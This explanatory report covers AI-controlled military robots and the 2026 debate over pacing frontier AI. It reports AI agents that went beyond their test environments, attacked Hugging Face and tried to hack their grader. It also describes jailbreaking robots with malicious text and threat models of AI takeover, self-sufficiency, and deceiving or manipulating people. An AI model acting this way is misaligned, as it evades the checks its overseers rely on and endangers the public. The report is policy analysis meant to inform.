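# Military robots run by AI and the debate over the pace of AI development

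## Military robots, AI models and the 2026 debate on slowing AI

A military robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them for an armed force, whether or not a person steers it. The term includes flying drones, uncrewed boats, tracked vehicles that carry ammunition to trenches, and machines that walk on two or four legs. Bomb-disposal units have driven robots by remote control since the 1970s, but the software has changed. The AI models that answer questions and write computer programs can also plan a robot's tasks, and related models can turn camera images into movement.

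In 2026, AI models became the subject of their own political debate. Employees and heads of the leading AI companies called for pacing, which means continuing to develop frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) but more slowly than is possible. The White House responded to the same worries with a voluntary safety accord. Participants have argued mostly about how fast models improve, who inspects them, and what to do when they break into computers they were not asked to access. Weapons have come up mainly as a reason not to fall behind China. Whether national security is a reason to include robots in the debate depends partly on how much of a robot an AI model actually runs, and partly on what the people who want to slow AI have proposed.

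### Steering, moving, choosing a target, firing

Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, a survey of ten technologies for policymakers, defines a robot as an engineered physical object that can sense itself or the world and physically affect the world. A robot needs sensors, motors or other actuators, a power source, and a control system that links the sensors to the actuators. It does not need AI. For example, a surgical robot that copies the movements of a surgeon's hands can work without it. Some AI systems, such as ChatGPT, have no physical body.

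Stanford University lists many unglamorous military uses for robots. Ground robots carry water, ammunition and blood under fire, bring back the wounded, clear mines and inspect tunnels where satellite navigation fails. Others watch a stretch of front for hours. Armed robots include ground vehicles with guns or grenade launchers, boats packed with explosives, and small drones that destroy themselves on their targets.

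An uncrewed ground vehicle is a wheeled or tracked robot with no one aboard. How much it does by itself is separate from what it carries. The Estonian company Milrem Robotics, for example, builds the THeMIS, a low tracked vehicle with a flat deck. An army could use one to bring water to a trench and later bolt a machine gun to the deck without changing how much the vehicle does by itself.

Under remote operation, a soldier in a dugout watches video from the vehicle's cameras and steers with a hand controller over a radio, cable or satellite link. The soldier also aims the gun through its camera and presses the trigger for every shot. If autonomy means how much of a task a machine does without a person's decision, the vehicle is a lethal robot with no autonomy.

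With autonomous movement, the soldier only marks a destination on a map. Software on the vehicle compares the camera images with the map, picks a path and steers around craters. The soldier may still control the gun by hand, though vehicles on supply runs have no gun.

Autonomous target selection is a step of a different kind. Software searches the video for the outlines of vehicles or people, chooses one and swings the gun toward it. If the soldier must then approve the shot, a person still decides whether to fire, though the software has decided at whom. (Software that merely draws a box around everything that looks like a truck, and leaves the choice to the soldier, assists with targeting but does not select.)

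With autonomous firing, the vehicle fires its gun without a further human act, but a person can still select the target. A soldier might pick out one particular truck and let the vehicle track it and shoot once it comes into range. The THeMIS becomes an autonomous weapon in the usual sense only when the army hands over both steps, so that the vehicle, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It could still need a soldier to drive it into position.

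Armies have a practical reason to give machines more autonomy, and it has little to do with frontier models. Jamming cuts the link between operator and machine, and a vehicle that depends on the link stops. Stanford University describes two remedies: a connection that an enemy cannot jam, such as a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the machine, or enough autonomy for the machine to navigate or recognise a target after the signal drops. Autonomy raises few objections for a supply vehicle, but for a gun the same reasoning leads toward selecting targets and firing without a person. The review finds that the legal and ethical questions about this use are unresolved and that the machines' reliability is still being evaluated.

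### How an AI model runs a robot

Engineers who put AI models in charge of a robot commonly divide the work into layers, because the decisions involved differ enormously in speed.

The top level is a planner, often the kind of language model used in chatbots. It receives a map, a list of the things the vehicle can do, and an instruction, such as to take six cans of water to the second platoon and bring back anyone wounded. It doesn't move the vehicle itself, but outputs a sequence of steps in words or program code, such as load, drive to this crossing, wait for a signal, and continue. The planner can take several seconds to produce a plan, which is acceptable if the vehicle needs a new one only every few minutes.

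The middle layer turns a step of the plan into motion. The newer approach uses a vision-language-action model, an AI model that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers typically start with a model that already connects pictures with words, then train it further on recordings of robots at work that pair each camera frame with the movement that followed. The model learns to predict the next movement much as a language model learns to predict the next word. For a robot arm, the output might be seven numbers, one for each joint and one for the gripper. For the THeMIS, it could be two, the speeds of the left and right tracks. The model predicts again from a new image a fraction of a second later, so small errors need not add up.

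A low-level controller runs below that. It reads the body's tilt, the joint angles and the motor load hundreds of times a second and adjusts the motors in response, without using language or general knowledge. On a tracked vehicle, it does little more than hold the speed that the layer above sets. On humanoid and quadruped robots, which walk on two legs or four, it keeps the machine upright, and developers often use a small neural network trained in simulation as the controller.

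This division largely determines which parts must run on the robot. The low-level controller must, because a walking robot would fall while waiting for corrections from a distant computer. The planner can run in a data centre or a command post because it needs the link only occasionally. The largest models have to run there, since a robot's onboard compute (the processors it carries) limits the size of the model it can run by itself. A vehicle with a generator can support more processors than a battery-powered robot dog. The middle layer can run in either place. A small vision-language-action model fits on the robot and keeps working when the link is jammed. A larger one may cope better with unexpected situations, but it needs a fast, steady connection, which is rarely available at the front line.

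A shortage of data holds the middle layer back more than anything else. Stanford University compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train Meta's Llama language model with the largest robot datasets, which contain about a million episodes, each the full record of one attempt at one task. Simulation is cheaper, but it tends to leave out the irregularities of real ground and objects, so developers have to calibrate it against real recordings. For humanoids, these recordings usually come from people operating the robots remotely. An army that remotely drives thousands of vehicles and keeps the video and steering commands is therefore also collecting data that could train a model to drive them.

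Humanoid robots remain a doubtful purchase for most jobs. Their appeal is that stairs, doors and tools are built for the human body. But according to the review, average selling prices were as high as $200,000 in 2024, battery life is short, and other kinds of robot do many tasks better.

Frontier models, the subject of the pacing debate, can contribute to a military robot in two ways. They can plan for it over a communications link, and they can help engineers write and test its software, which the robot can then run without a link to the models. The software that controls its movement or identifies a truck in an image can be far smaller than a frontier model.

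### The pacing debate, July to December 2026

The debate took its name from an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed by late July, according to *7/28*, an issue of the daily newsletter mtslive. They asked the US government to support international cooperation on the methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were worried about AI systems that build the next AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed, and both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI expressed support. In an unrelated item, the same issue reported that the White House was barring new foreign models of humanoid and quadruped robots from import or sale in the United States, while exempting existing ones.

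Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached beyond their test environments. In the most serious case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

That attack is one of two reasons *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives for slowing down. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could take over much of the internet's computers. The other reason is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which Amodei says has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about how capable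 ones go wrong. He argues that researchers now have something to study and that an extra year or two would be well spent on it.

Amodei does not propose a halt. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
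2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs the help of governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei first names the dangers of losing control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. He brings up weapons when he turns to China, in a passage that Bauschard (2026), a debate coach and writer on education, quotes in the critical reply *The Race to What?* Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects pulled ahead, they could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". The threat from drones thus helps set the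 limit on how much slowing Amodei will accept.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, responded favourably. Karpf (2026) was less favourable in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

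Two weeks later the government endorsed a form of self-regulation. On September 29 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title promises more than the document deals with: as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the contents. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

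- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks to watch;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above.

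Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open that laws might one day codify the measures. For now the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as companies taking responsibility. Amodei's description seems more accurate because, although the outside auditors resemble his first step, nothing in the four layers limits how fast anyone builds.

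The four layers do not deal with weapons either. In the newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) mainly criticizes the signatories for not addressing autonomous weapons or AI-powered drones, whether used in war or by terrorists. Mascellino's list of risks supports this criticism. One clause comes close to covering military robots, because a robot is a technical system. A company would fail to meet the accord's terms if its model took over a vehicle that nobody had asked it to touch, but not if the model steered the same vehicle on an army's orders. The accord deals with models that depart from their instructions, while most worries about military robots are about what happens when the machines follow them. The accord also does not cover a manufacturer that trains only a small model to run on its vehicles.

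In November, Amodei (2026) restated the three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and sharpened the third, arguing that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety while holding firm on export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell a technology abroad or forbid the sale. He still regards a stop or a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Part 2 adds an outline for legislation with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, put them through tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The fourth principle is a speed limit to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and the fifth is pacing. All five regulate how companies develop and check models, and none is about robots or weapons.

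Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. Amodei also argues that the United States has a large enough advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz supports all this but thinks the safety standard that Anthropic holds up for others is still woefully inadequate.

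On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Altman and company president Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability, and move each limit only after showing that their safeguards suffice, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. The objection matters especially for robots, because perplexity does not measure how well a model drives a vehicle over broken ground. A limit on perplexity would constrain military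 machines only indirectly, by limiting whatever help better text models give the people who build them.

### One premise, two conclusions

Amodei's worries about AI-driven armies predate the pacing essays and did not begin with China. In January, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he treated autonomous weapons as a hard case for democracies, neither plainly acceptable nor plainly forbidden. His main concern was that too few people would have "fingers on the button". In March, in remarks reported by Business Today (2026), he explained that soldiers follow orders but can question or refuse unlawful ones. An army of millions of autonomous drones would have no soldiers to refuse, he argued, and one person might command all of it.

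This is an argument for restraint. The September essay starts from the same premise, that AI can turn machines into decisive military force, but uses it to argue for limiting restraint: if such drones are coming, democracies must not let China have them first. The two arguments are compatible, since a person can want fewer such weapons in the world and also not want their own side to be the only one without them. But the second argument also assumes that a lead in models will become a lead in machines. Bauschard disputes this and denies that a place on a leaderboard of models measures either side's power to use force. Someone has to design the aircraft, source the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the war, and the United States might have the best model while China has the stronger robotics industry. Bauschard accepts that America needs drones and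 defences to match China's, and that it cannot simply stop developing AI.

If Bauschard is right, a few months' delay at the frontier might set an army back very little, because its progress would depend on factories and trained operators. The delay might also protect people less than its supporters hope, since small models on cheap vehicles would keep improving and no proposal so far covers them. But he may underrate the models. If frontier AI comes to do much of the design and programming of robots, a lead in AI could become a lead in robots faster than the history of factories suggests. Slowing down would then be a greater military disadvantage, but would also prevent more harm. If AI's military power arrives through machines, a debate about models alone may misjudge the danger, the disadvantages of restraint, or both.

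## The case for counting robots because they let AI act in the world

An AI model in a data centre can write to people, pay them and operate machines over a network, but it cannot lift anything. The case for counting robots starts from that limit, and Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* puts it most directly. (Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder that supports research on AI safety.) The argument has four steps:

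1. For now, an AI system that causes physical harm mostly has to do it through people.
2. People can refuse, and the most dangerous plans need several people to go along with them.
3. A strong and dexterous robot does the same work without having to agree to it.
4. The danger of a given model therefore depends partly on how many capable robots it could control.

Suppose an AI model, acting for a criminal or on its own, tries to move forty crates from a warehouse to a fuel depot. Today it has to hire a driver and two loaders, and any of them may ask what is inside. If robots load the lorry and the lorry drives itself, the model only has to break into the software that runs them.

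If the argument is right, the pacing proposals of 2026 have a gap, because they judge a model by what it can do when evaluators test it. A company could test a model in 2026 and correctly find the risk acceptable, but that finding could be wrong by 2032, because the model could then reach millions of machines that did not exist when it was tested.

As an extreme case, Coefficient Giving imagines an army of robots that can reach remote islands, maintain itself and operate without human cooperation. It adds that much less than this might be catastrophic, such as a machine that could attack particular world leaders or run a biological laboratory alone. These scenarios require very different robots, and some of those are much closer to existing robots than others.

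### Robots that an attacker could take over

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, presents the most detailed version of the security argument. It covers robots that people buy for ordinary purposes, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones, and household and warehouse machines. Its central claim is that millions of these could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

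The claim rests on the software that controls robots. Thousands of robots of one type may share the same software and the same flaws, so an intruder who finds a flaw, or takes over the maker's update channel, could change all of them. The intruder would still need many people to direct the robots through unfamiliar streets and buildings. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Vermeer and colleagues describe as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, would remove that need. It could find the flaws and then run the hijacked machines, each adapting to its surroundings. The researchers call this a robotics insider threat because the machine is already in the building, so the attacker has nothing to smuggle past the guards.

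There is some small-scale evidence for the hijacking step. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, report research showing that commercial robots run by language models inherit those models' weakness to jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get around safety rules. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research laboratory for robot safety, describe trials in which malicious text on posters and bags got past the safety mechanisms of real robots. But a poster affects only the robots that see it, and the catastrophic scenarios depend on taking over a whole fleet at once, which is much harder.

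Vermeer and colleagues sort the threats by who is behind them and how bad they could get:

| Who uses the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, extortion | Isolated assaults | One attack with mass casualties | None listed |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several attacks with mass casualties |
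| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |

The main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks, while others block the roads and the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs would be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people who know how to do them. But the robots in this example mostly just deliver the explosives. Obtaining and loading them would still require either people or machines with far better hands than today's.

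A hostile state might not need to hack robots that its own companies had made. Vermeer and colleagues point out that many leading makers of humanoids are Chinese, and warn of large-scale spying and sabotage if these companies become the main suppliers to the United States. Ten months later, the White House barred new foreign humanoid and quadruped models, a step that fits this reasoning.

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard compute to run an AGI model. Such a robot could reach places where it can do harm, use whatever it finds there, and keep going after someone cuts its connection. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner has very little mobility, dexterity or compute. Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving each robot only the processing power its job requires, to make it less useful to an AGI-enabled attacker. This works only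 if defenders can also cut the robot's link to models in distant data centres.

To manage the risk they propose a pyramid of three layers. At the base is safe design: a robot that malfunctions should get itself to a place where it can wait harmlessly, and people should monitor the crucial points of a hazardous operation. Above that comes security against tampering and hacking. Law is at the top, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards, and bans on the riskiest uses or combinations of features. The authors also give sample rules, which they present as illustrations that would need adapting to each setting:

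- Keep AGI out of the systems that control mobile robots. They would run narrower AI, specialised for navigation and the task, though an AGI model might have helped to create it.
- Forbid AGI to build or download robot controllers unless a person authorises and supervises it.
- Block wireless signals from all but authorised sources.
- Install software updates only when the robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.
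- Limit speed, range of motion and force where the job allows it.
- Require a secure radio link for human controllers, a receiver for signals that keep robots away from sites such as refineries, a safe way to shut down, and a beacon that announces the robot's position and status.

The rule that robots can receive software updates only at charging stations is the most direct answer to the fear of a hostile update. Nobody could alter a whole fleet over the air, and a bad update would reach only the robots that had plugged in since its release. The rule wouldn't stop an attacker or manufacturer who corrupted the update before the charging stations received it.

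Some of the rules also conflict. Every radio channel for stopping a robot is another that an intruder might imitate. Alt and colleagues describe a similar dilemma. Shutting down a fleet that has no permanent connection may require visits to warehouses, hospitals and people's homes, but a permanent connection is itself a security risk.

Vermeer and colleagues find few restrictions, if any, that would reduce the danger across the board without harming economic competitiveness, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They would therefore base restrictions on where a robot is used, allowing one that vacuums floors in most homes and offices but not in the Oval Office or a military command centre. They would ban the production and sale of armed, general-purpose AGI robots for all civilian uses, even if armed forces could still have them. They do not ask AI developers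 to slow down, but they want the government to set up dedicated institutions, comparable to those that oversee American aviation, while robot designs are still easy to change.

A footnote in the paper excludes robots that an enemy state builds itself and uses in war. The rules would not help against them, since a government cannot decide where its enemy's robots get their updates. The paper also offers no evidence on whether an enemy's robot army is a reason to slow AI development or to speed it up. It does support treating hackable and imported robots as a national-security problem, and the same logic plausibly extends to an army's own machines, which also run on software that someone has to update.

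### An AI that no longer needs people

A different argument concerns AI systems that act against people in general, without a human attacker directing them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone that she considers clearer than AGI. This population would consist of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them. If every human died, these systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely.

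Today's AI systems would not last long on their own. Chips fail, cooling pumps wear out, and power stations need fuel and repairs. Making a replacement chip requires a factory full of extremely precise machines, which need parts of their own, and mines that supply very pure quartz. People do much of this work. An AI system that killed everyone would therefore cause its own shutdown, unless it had first acquired machines that could do that work.

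Coefficient Giving cites Cotra for the claim that any durable AI takeover requires self-sufficiency, but her own claim is more limited. She holds that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they wiped out everyone, but accepts that they might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They could also manipulate or coerce people into building what they need. A shortage of capable robots therefore protects against extinction much better than against takeover.

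RAND researchers reached a similar condition in a study of extinction risk. According to The Sociable, they concluded that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, access to key systems that control physical equipment, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Michael Vermeer, the lead author of the robot paper, is doubtful about such scenarios, and wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible concerns than AI doom. Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that once people had lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked to acquire the physical means. On that view, robots matter to the eventual outcome, but the decisive event is the earlier loss of control, which may not involve them.

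*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

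Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether software or hardware is holding robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly software. She says manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, so a sufficiently capable model could be put to use in existing robots. Lee answers that no robot hand comes near the human hand in touch and precision, and that reliability may be an even bigger obstacle, since a robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out after a week. He adds that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels that bring people lunch, worked well six years earlier and seemed about to spread everywhere, but still had not.

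Lee's other worry is tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but manuals don't include. He suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects companies to train models on this knowledge because automating chip factories would be so profitable, and future models to work out much of the rest by trial and error. She adds that a very advanced AI might become self-sufficient without robots, by inventing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

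Lee's argument about full self-sufficiency is more convincing, at least for robots. The definition allows no human help, so robots would have to do even the most awkward 1 percent of jobs, which they do worst. But Cotra herself thinks weaker milestones will matter more for policy, especially how many people an AI population still needs. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Lee doubts it will fall that far, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world and need people on site, at a mine in Chile for example.

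The robots that would make AI self-sufficient are those that can climb a pylon, replace a pump or repair another robot. A tracked vehicle with a gun does not help with this, so a count of armed drones would be almost useless for measuring progress towards self-sufficiency. Armed robots matter more in the weaker scenario, where AI systems still need people who would rather not help them, because the AI could use weapons it controls to keep those people working.

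### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar's argument about an "industrial explosion" is mainly economic. In Coefficient Giving's summary, the shortage of human labour has been the main limit on how fast industry can grow. If AI and robots could replace most skilled workers, factories and robots would build more factories and robots, so increasing output would also increase the workforce.

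The speed of the loop matters because the growth compounds. If 10,000 robots and their factories can double the number of robots every year, there will be about 10 million robots after ten years. If each doubling takes a month, the same growth takes ten months. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits natural resources would set. They divide the process into three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce without people, and finally manufacturing becomes precise to the atom.

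The opening phase is the most plausible part because it needs no robots better than today's. Rodriguez relates that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines car factories switching to making robots, as civilian factories switched to weapons in wartime, with superintelligent models in a data centre steering the robots as they weld and drive screws. Alternatively, the models could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. Kokotajlo expects whoever does this first to gain enormous economic and military advantages, and he expects the default path to end in an AI takeover.

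The later phases require robots to do far more. Doubling the number of robots also means doubling the supply of motors, copper, batteries and electricity, and whichever grows most slowly limits the pace. Robots would have to be skilled at nearly all the physical jobs in that chain, but Alt and colleagues note that current models still fail on manipulation tasks not covered in training. Price may be less of an obstacle. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

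*Toward deep automation* dismisses factories full of humanoids as a naive idea of advanced automation. Even if that is right, specialised machines could also close the loop, so anyone who tracked only humanoids might miss the start of the explosion.

Coefficient Giving cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation train on roughly 1 percent of the compute used by frontier models in other fields, and that compute does not currently limit them. Limiting the training of frontier models would therefore do little directly to slow progress in robotic manipulation, though it would still slow the arrival of the superintelligent AI that acts as foreman in Kokotajlo's story.

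Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power. If so, Bauschard's point that factories decide wars would matter much more, and a lead in models would protect democracies less than Amodei assumes in his plan. This is the most speculative argument for counting robots, because it requires both machines that can do most skilled physical work and supply chains that can grow as fast as the number of machines.

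### Soldiers who can refuse

Even dictators depend on other people. A general who wants to seize the capital needs troops to march on it, and they may refuse. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that soldiers' reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. If robots fully replaced soldiers and obeyed one person, that person could stage a coup without anyone's support. Alt and colleagues write that the number of people who must agree to a coup would fall from thousands to a few at the top.

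Forethought describes four ways military robots might make a coup possible. An army might buy robots built to obey the head of state even when the orders are illegal, perhaps because a crisis left no time to decide how they should handle such orders. An AI developer might build a secret loyalty into systems the army later uses. An attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else might take control of the robots. Or a small group might secretly build its own robot force, which is the only route that works even if the state's army has no autonomous robots. For the other three, the army would not have to be fully automated, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

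One remedy, proposed by Forethought, is to build military AI that judges for itself whether an order is legal and sometimes disobeys even when a commander insists. This is difficult to specify because courts and presidents may disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis, and a would-be dictator could use AI to draft a convincing legal justification. Armies may also dislike the idea of a weapon that can refuse orders. Forethought therefore adds safeguards that don't rely on a machine's judgment. It recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy their systems from several suppliers.

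In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published eight months before his call for pacing, Amodei (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole populations. He argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that AI would remove that limit. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by a powerful AI and all coordinated by an even more powerful one. Such a swarm could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen around.

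Amodei does not want to ban these weapons, because they could help defend Ukraine or Taiwan. He asks for great caution and stronger oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive, and he would consider treating some offensive uses as crimes against humanity. By contrast, he sees mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a democratic government against its own people as entirely illegitimate.

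He also answers the objection that countries could defend themselves with their own drones. He says this would work only if their AI were about as powerful as the attacker's, because otherwise they could not match the attacker's drones in quality or quantity. Defence therefore depends on who has the best AI, and his first remedy is to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China. This is probably why his later pacing proposals leave out robots. He accepts that AI becomes more dangerous when it controls machines, but he thinks restrictions should target the AI.

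The robots in these scenarios do not exist yet. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts, and Amodei said in January that fully autonomous weapons were coming but had not arrived. To hold a capital, robots would have to search buildings, guard doors and tell a minister from a cleaner. Killing people in a square requires much less, because a cheap drone with a small model can attack anyone it detects in an area. That drone cannot refuse orders either, so part of the check that soldiers provide by being able to refuse could disappear well before robots can replace an infantry battalion.

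However, a soldier who steers and fires a robot remotely can still refuse to operate it. This check weakens as each operator supervises more machines, and it disappears when the machines select and attack targets by themselves. Cotra's question about how many people an AI population still needs can also be applied to an army, by asking how many people must cooperate before it can use a given amount of force. That number depends much more on the robots' autonomy and the chain of command than on how many robots the army owns.

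### Harm that needs no robots

Some of the dangers do not depend on better robots. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 required no robot. Amodei ranks biological weapons as the most serious route to mass killing, with possibly millions of deaths, and the worry there is that a person would follow a model's instructions. He considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people.

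Amodei responds to the objection that AI has no body by first arguing that it could take control of self-driving cars and other existing machines, speed up robotics research, or build its own robots. He then argues that AI may not need a physical presence, because people already often act on behalf of someone they have never met. He adds in a footnote that AI systems could manipulate people or pay them. Coefficient Giving concedes part of this, citing cases in which people came to believe that an AI system was sentient and tried to do what they thought it wanted.

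These examples weaken the claim that people can refuse, because people can refuse only if they know what they are taking part in. The driver who moves the forty crates may believe that they contain floor tiles, and a model that plans well could divide a crime into errands that each look innocent. Refusal offers much better protection when the act is obvious to the person performing it, as with an order to fire on a crowd, which nobody can disguise as an errand. The argument about soldiers therefore seems stronger than the general argument about human hands, and it is also more clearly about military robots.

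Cyberattacks and people persuaded by AI will probably do serious harm before hijacked robots do, but the dangers are connected. In RAND's scenario the attacker hacks the robots to gain control of them, so models that are better at hacking make every robot already in use more dangerous. Robots also make the harm from a break-in harder to reverse, because a company can often restore its files from a backup but cannot undo the injuries or deaths caused by a hijacked lorry. Evaluators who test whether a model can break into computers could therefore also ask which machines those computers control, and repeat the question as the number of robots grows.

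## The case for building military robots faster

Many people accept that robots give AI physical force and conclude that their own country needs more of that force. In the United States, robot makers, investors and national-security writers describe robotics as a race with China, and want robots built quickly whatever governments decide about frontier models. They argue that robots deter attack, save soldiers' lives and make force more precise, and that rivals will build them anyway. These arguments are separate, so an army could buy robots to retrieve its wounded without believing that armed robots would deter anyone.

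Several advocates of building military robots faster have money at stake. Sankaet Pathak runs Foundation, a San Francisco company that builds humanoid robots meant to carry weapons. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post feature, quotes him as saying that a peaceful world comes from "being strong" and that arbitrary limits get in the way. Foundation says it has a $24 million Pentagon contract, but *Exclusive-South Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (Jeans, 2026) reports that the company had stopped paying its employees by November and was counting on an investment from the South Korean conglomerate Base Group. Eric Trump, the president's son, is Foundation's chief strategy adviser.

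The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the most detailed economic version of the argument. Casado and Neuberger (2025), in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, call robotics "the hard power part of AI" and want the United States to let companies try out robots without asking permission first. The firm has invested more than $1 billion in defence technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), so it would profit from both lighter rules and larger military orders.

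Michael Sobolik works at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. His paper *Embodied AI: How the US Can Beat China to the Next Tech Frontier* (2025) uses the race with China to argue for a wider programme against the Chinese Communist Party, with subsidies for American manufacturers, export controls and bans on Chinese robots. Sobolik does not sell robots, but he stands to gain influence for that programme. Michèle Flournoy, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under President Obama, discloses that she has advised Shield AI, a maker of AI-piloted drones, and now advises the defence AI company Rhombus Power.

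### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Flournoy (2023), in *AI Is Already at War*, responded to an earlier call to pause AI development. She considered a pause impossible and also a mistake, because China might then build a military that could act faster than America's. Her main example is a war over Taiwan, in which China would be fighting close to home and could mass its forces easily, while American units would have to travel a long way and would arrive in smaller numbers. Large numbers of cheap uncrewed machines, working with crewed ships and aircraft, could "compensate somewhat" for this disadvantage. A Chinese planner who expected to face them would have to assume heavier losses and a less certain result, and might advise against invading.

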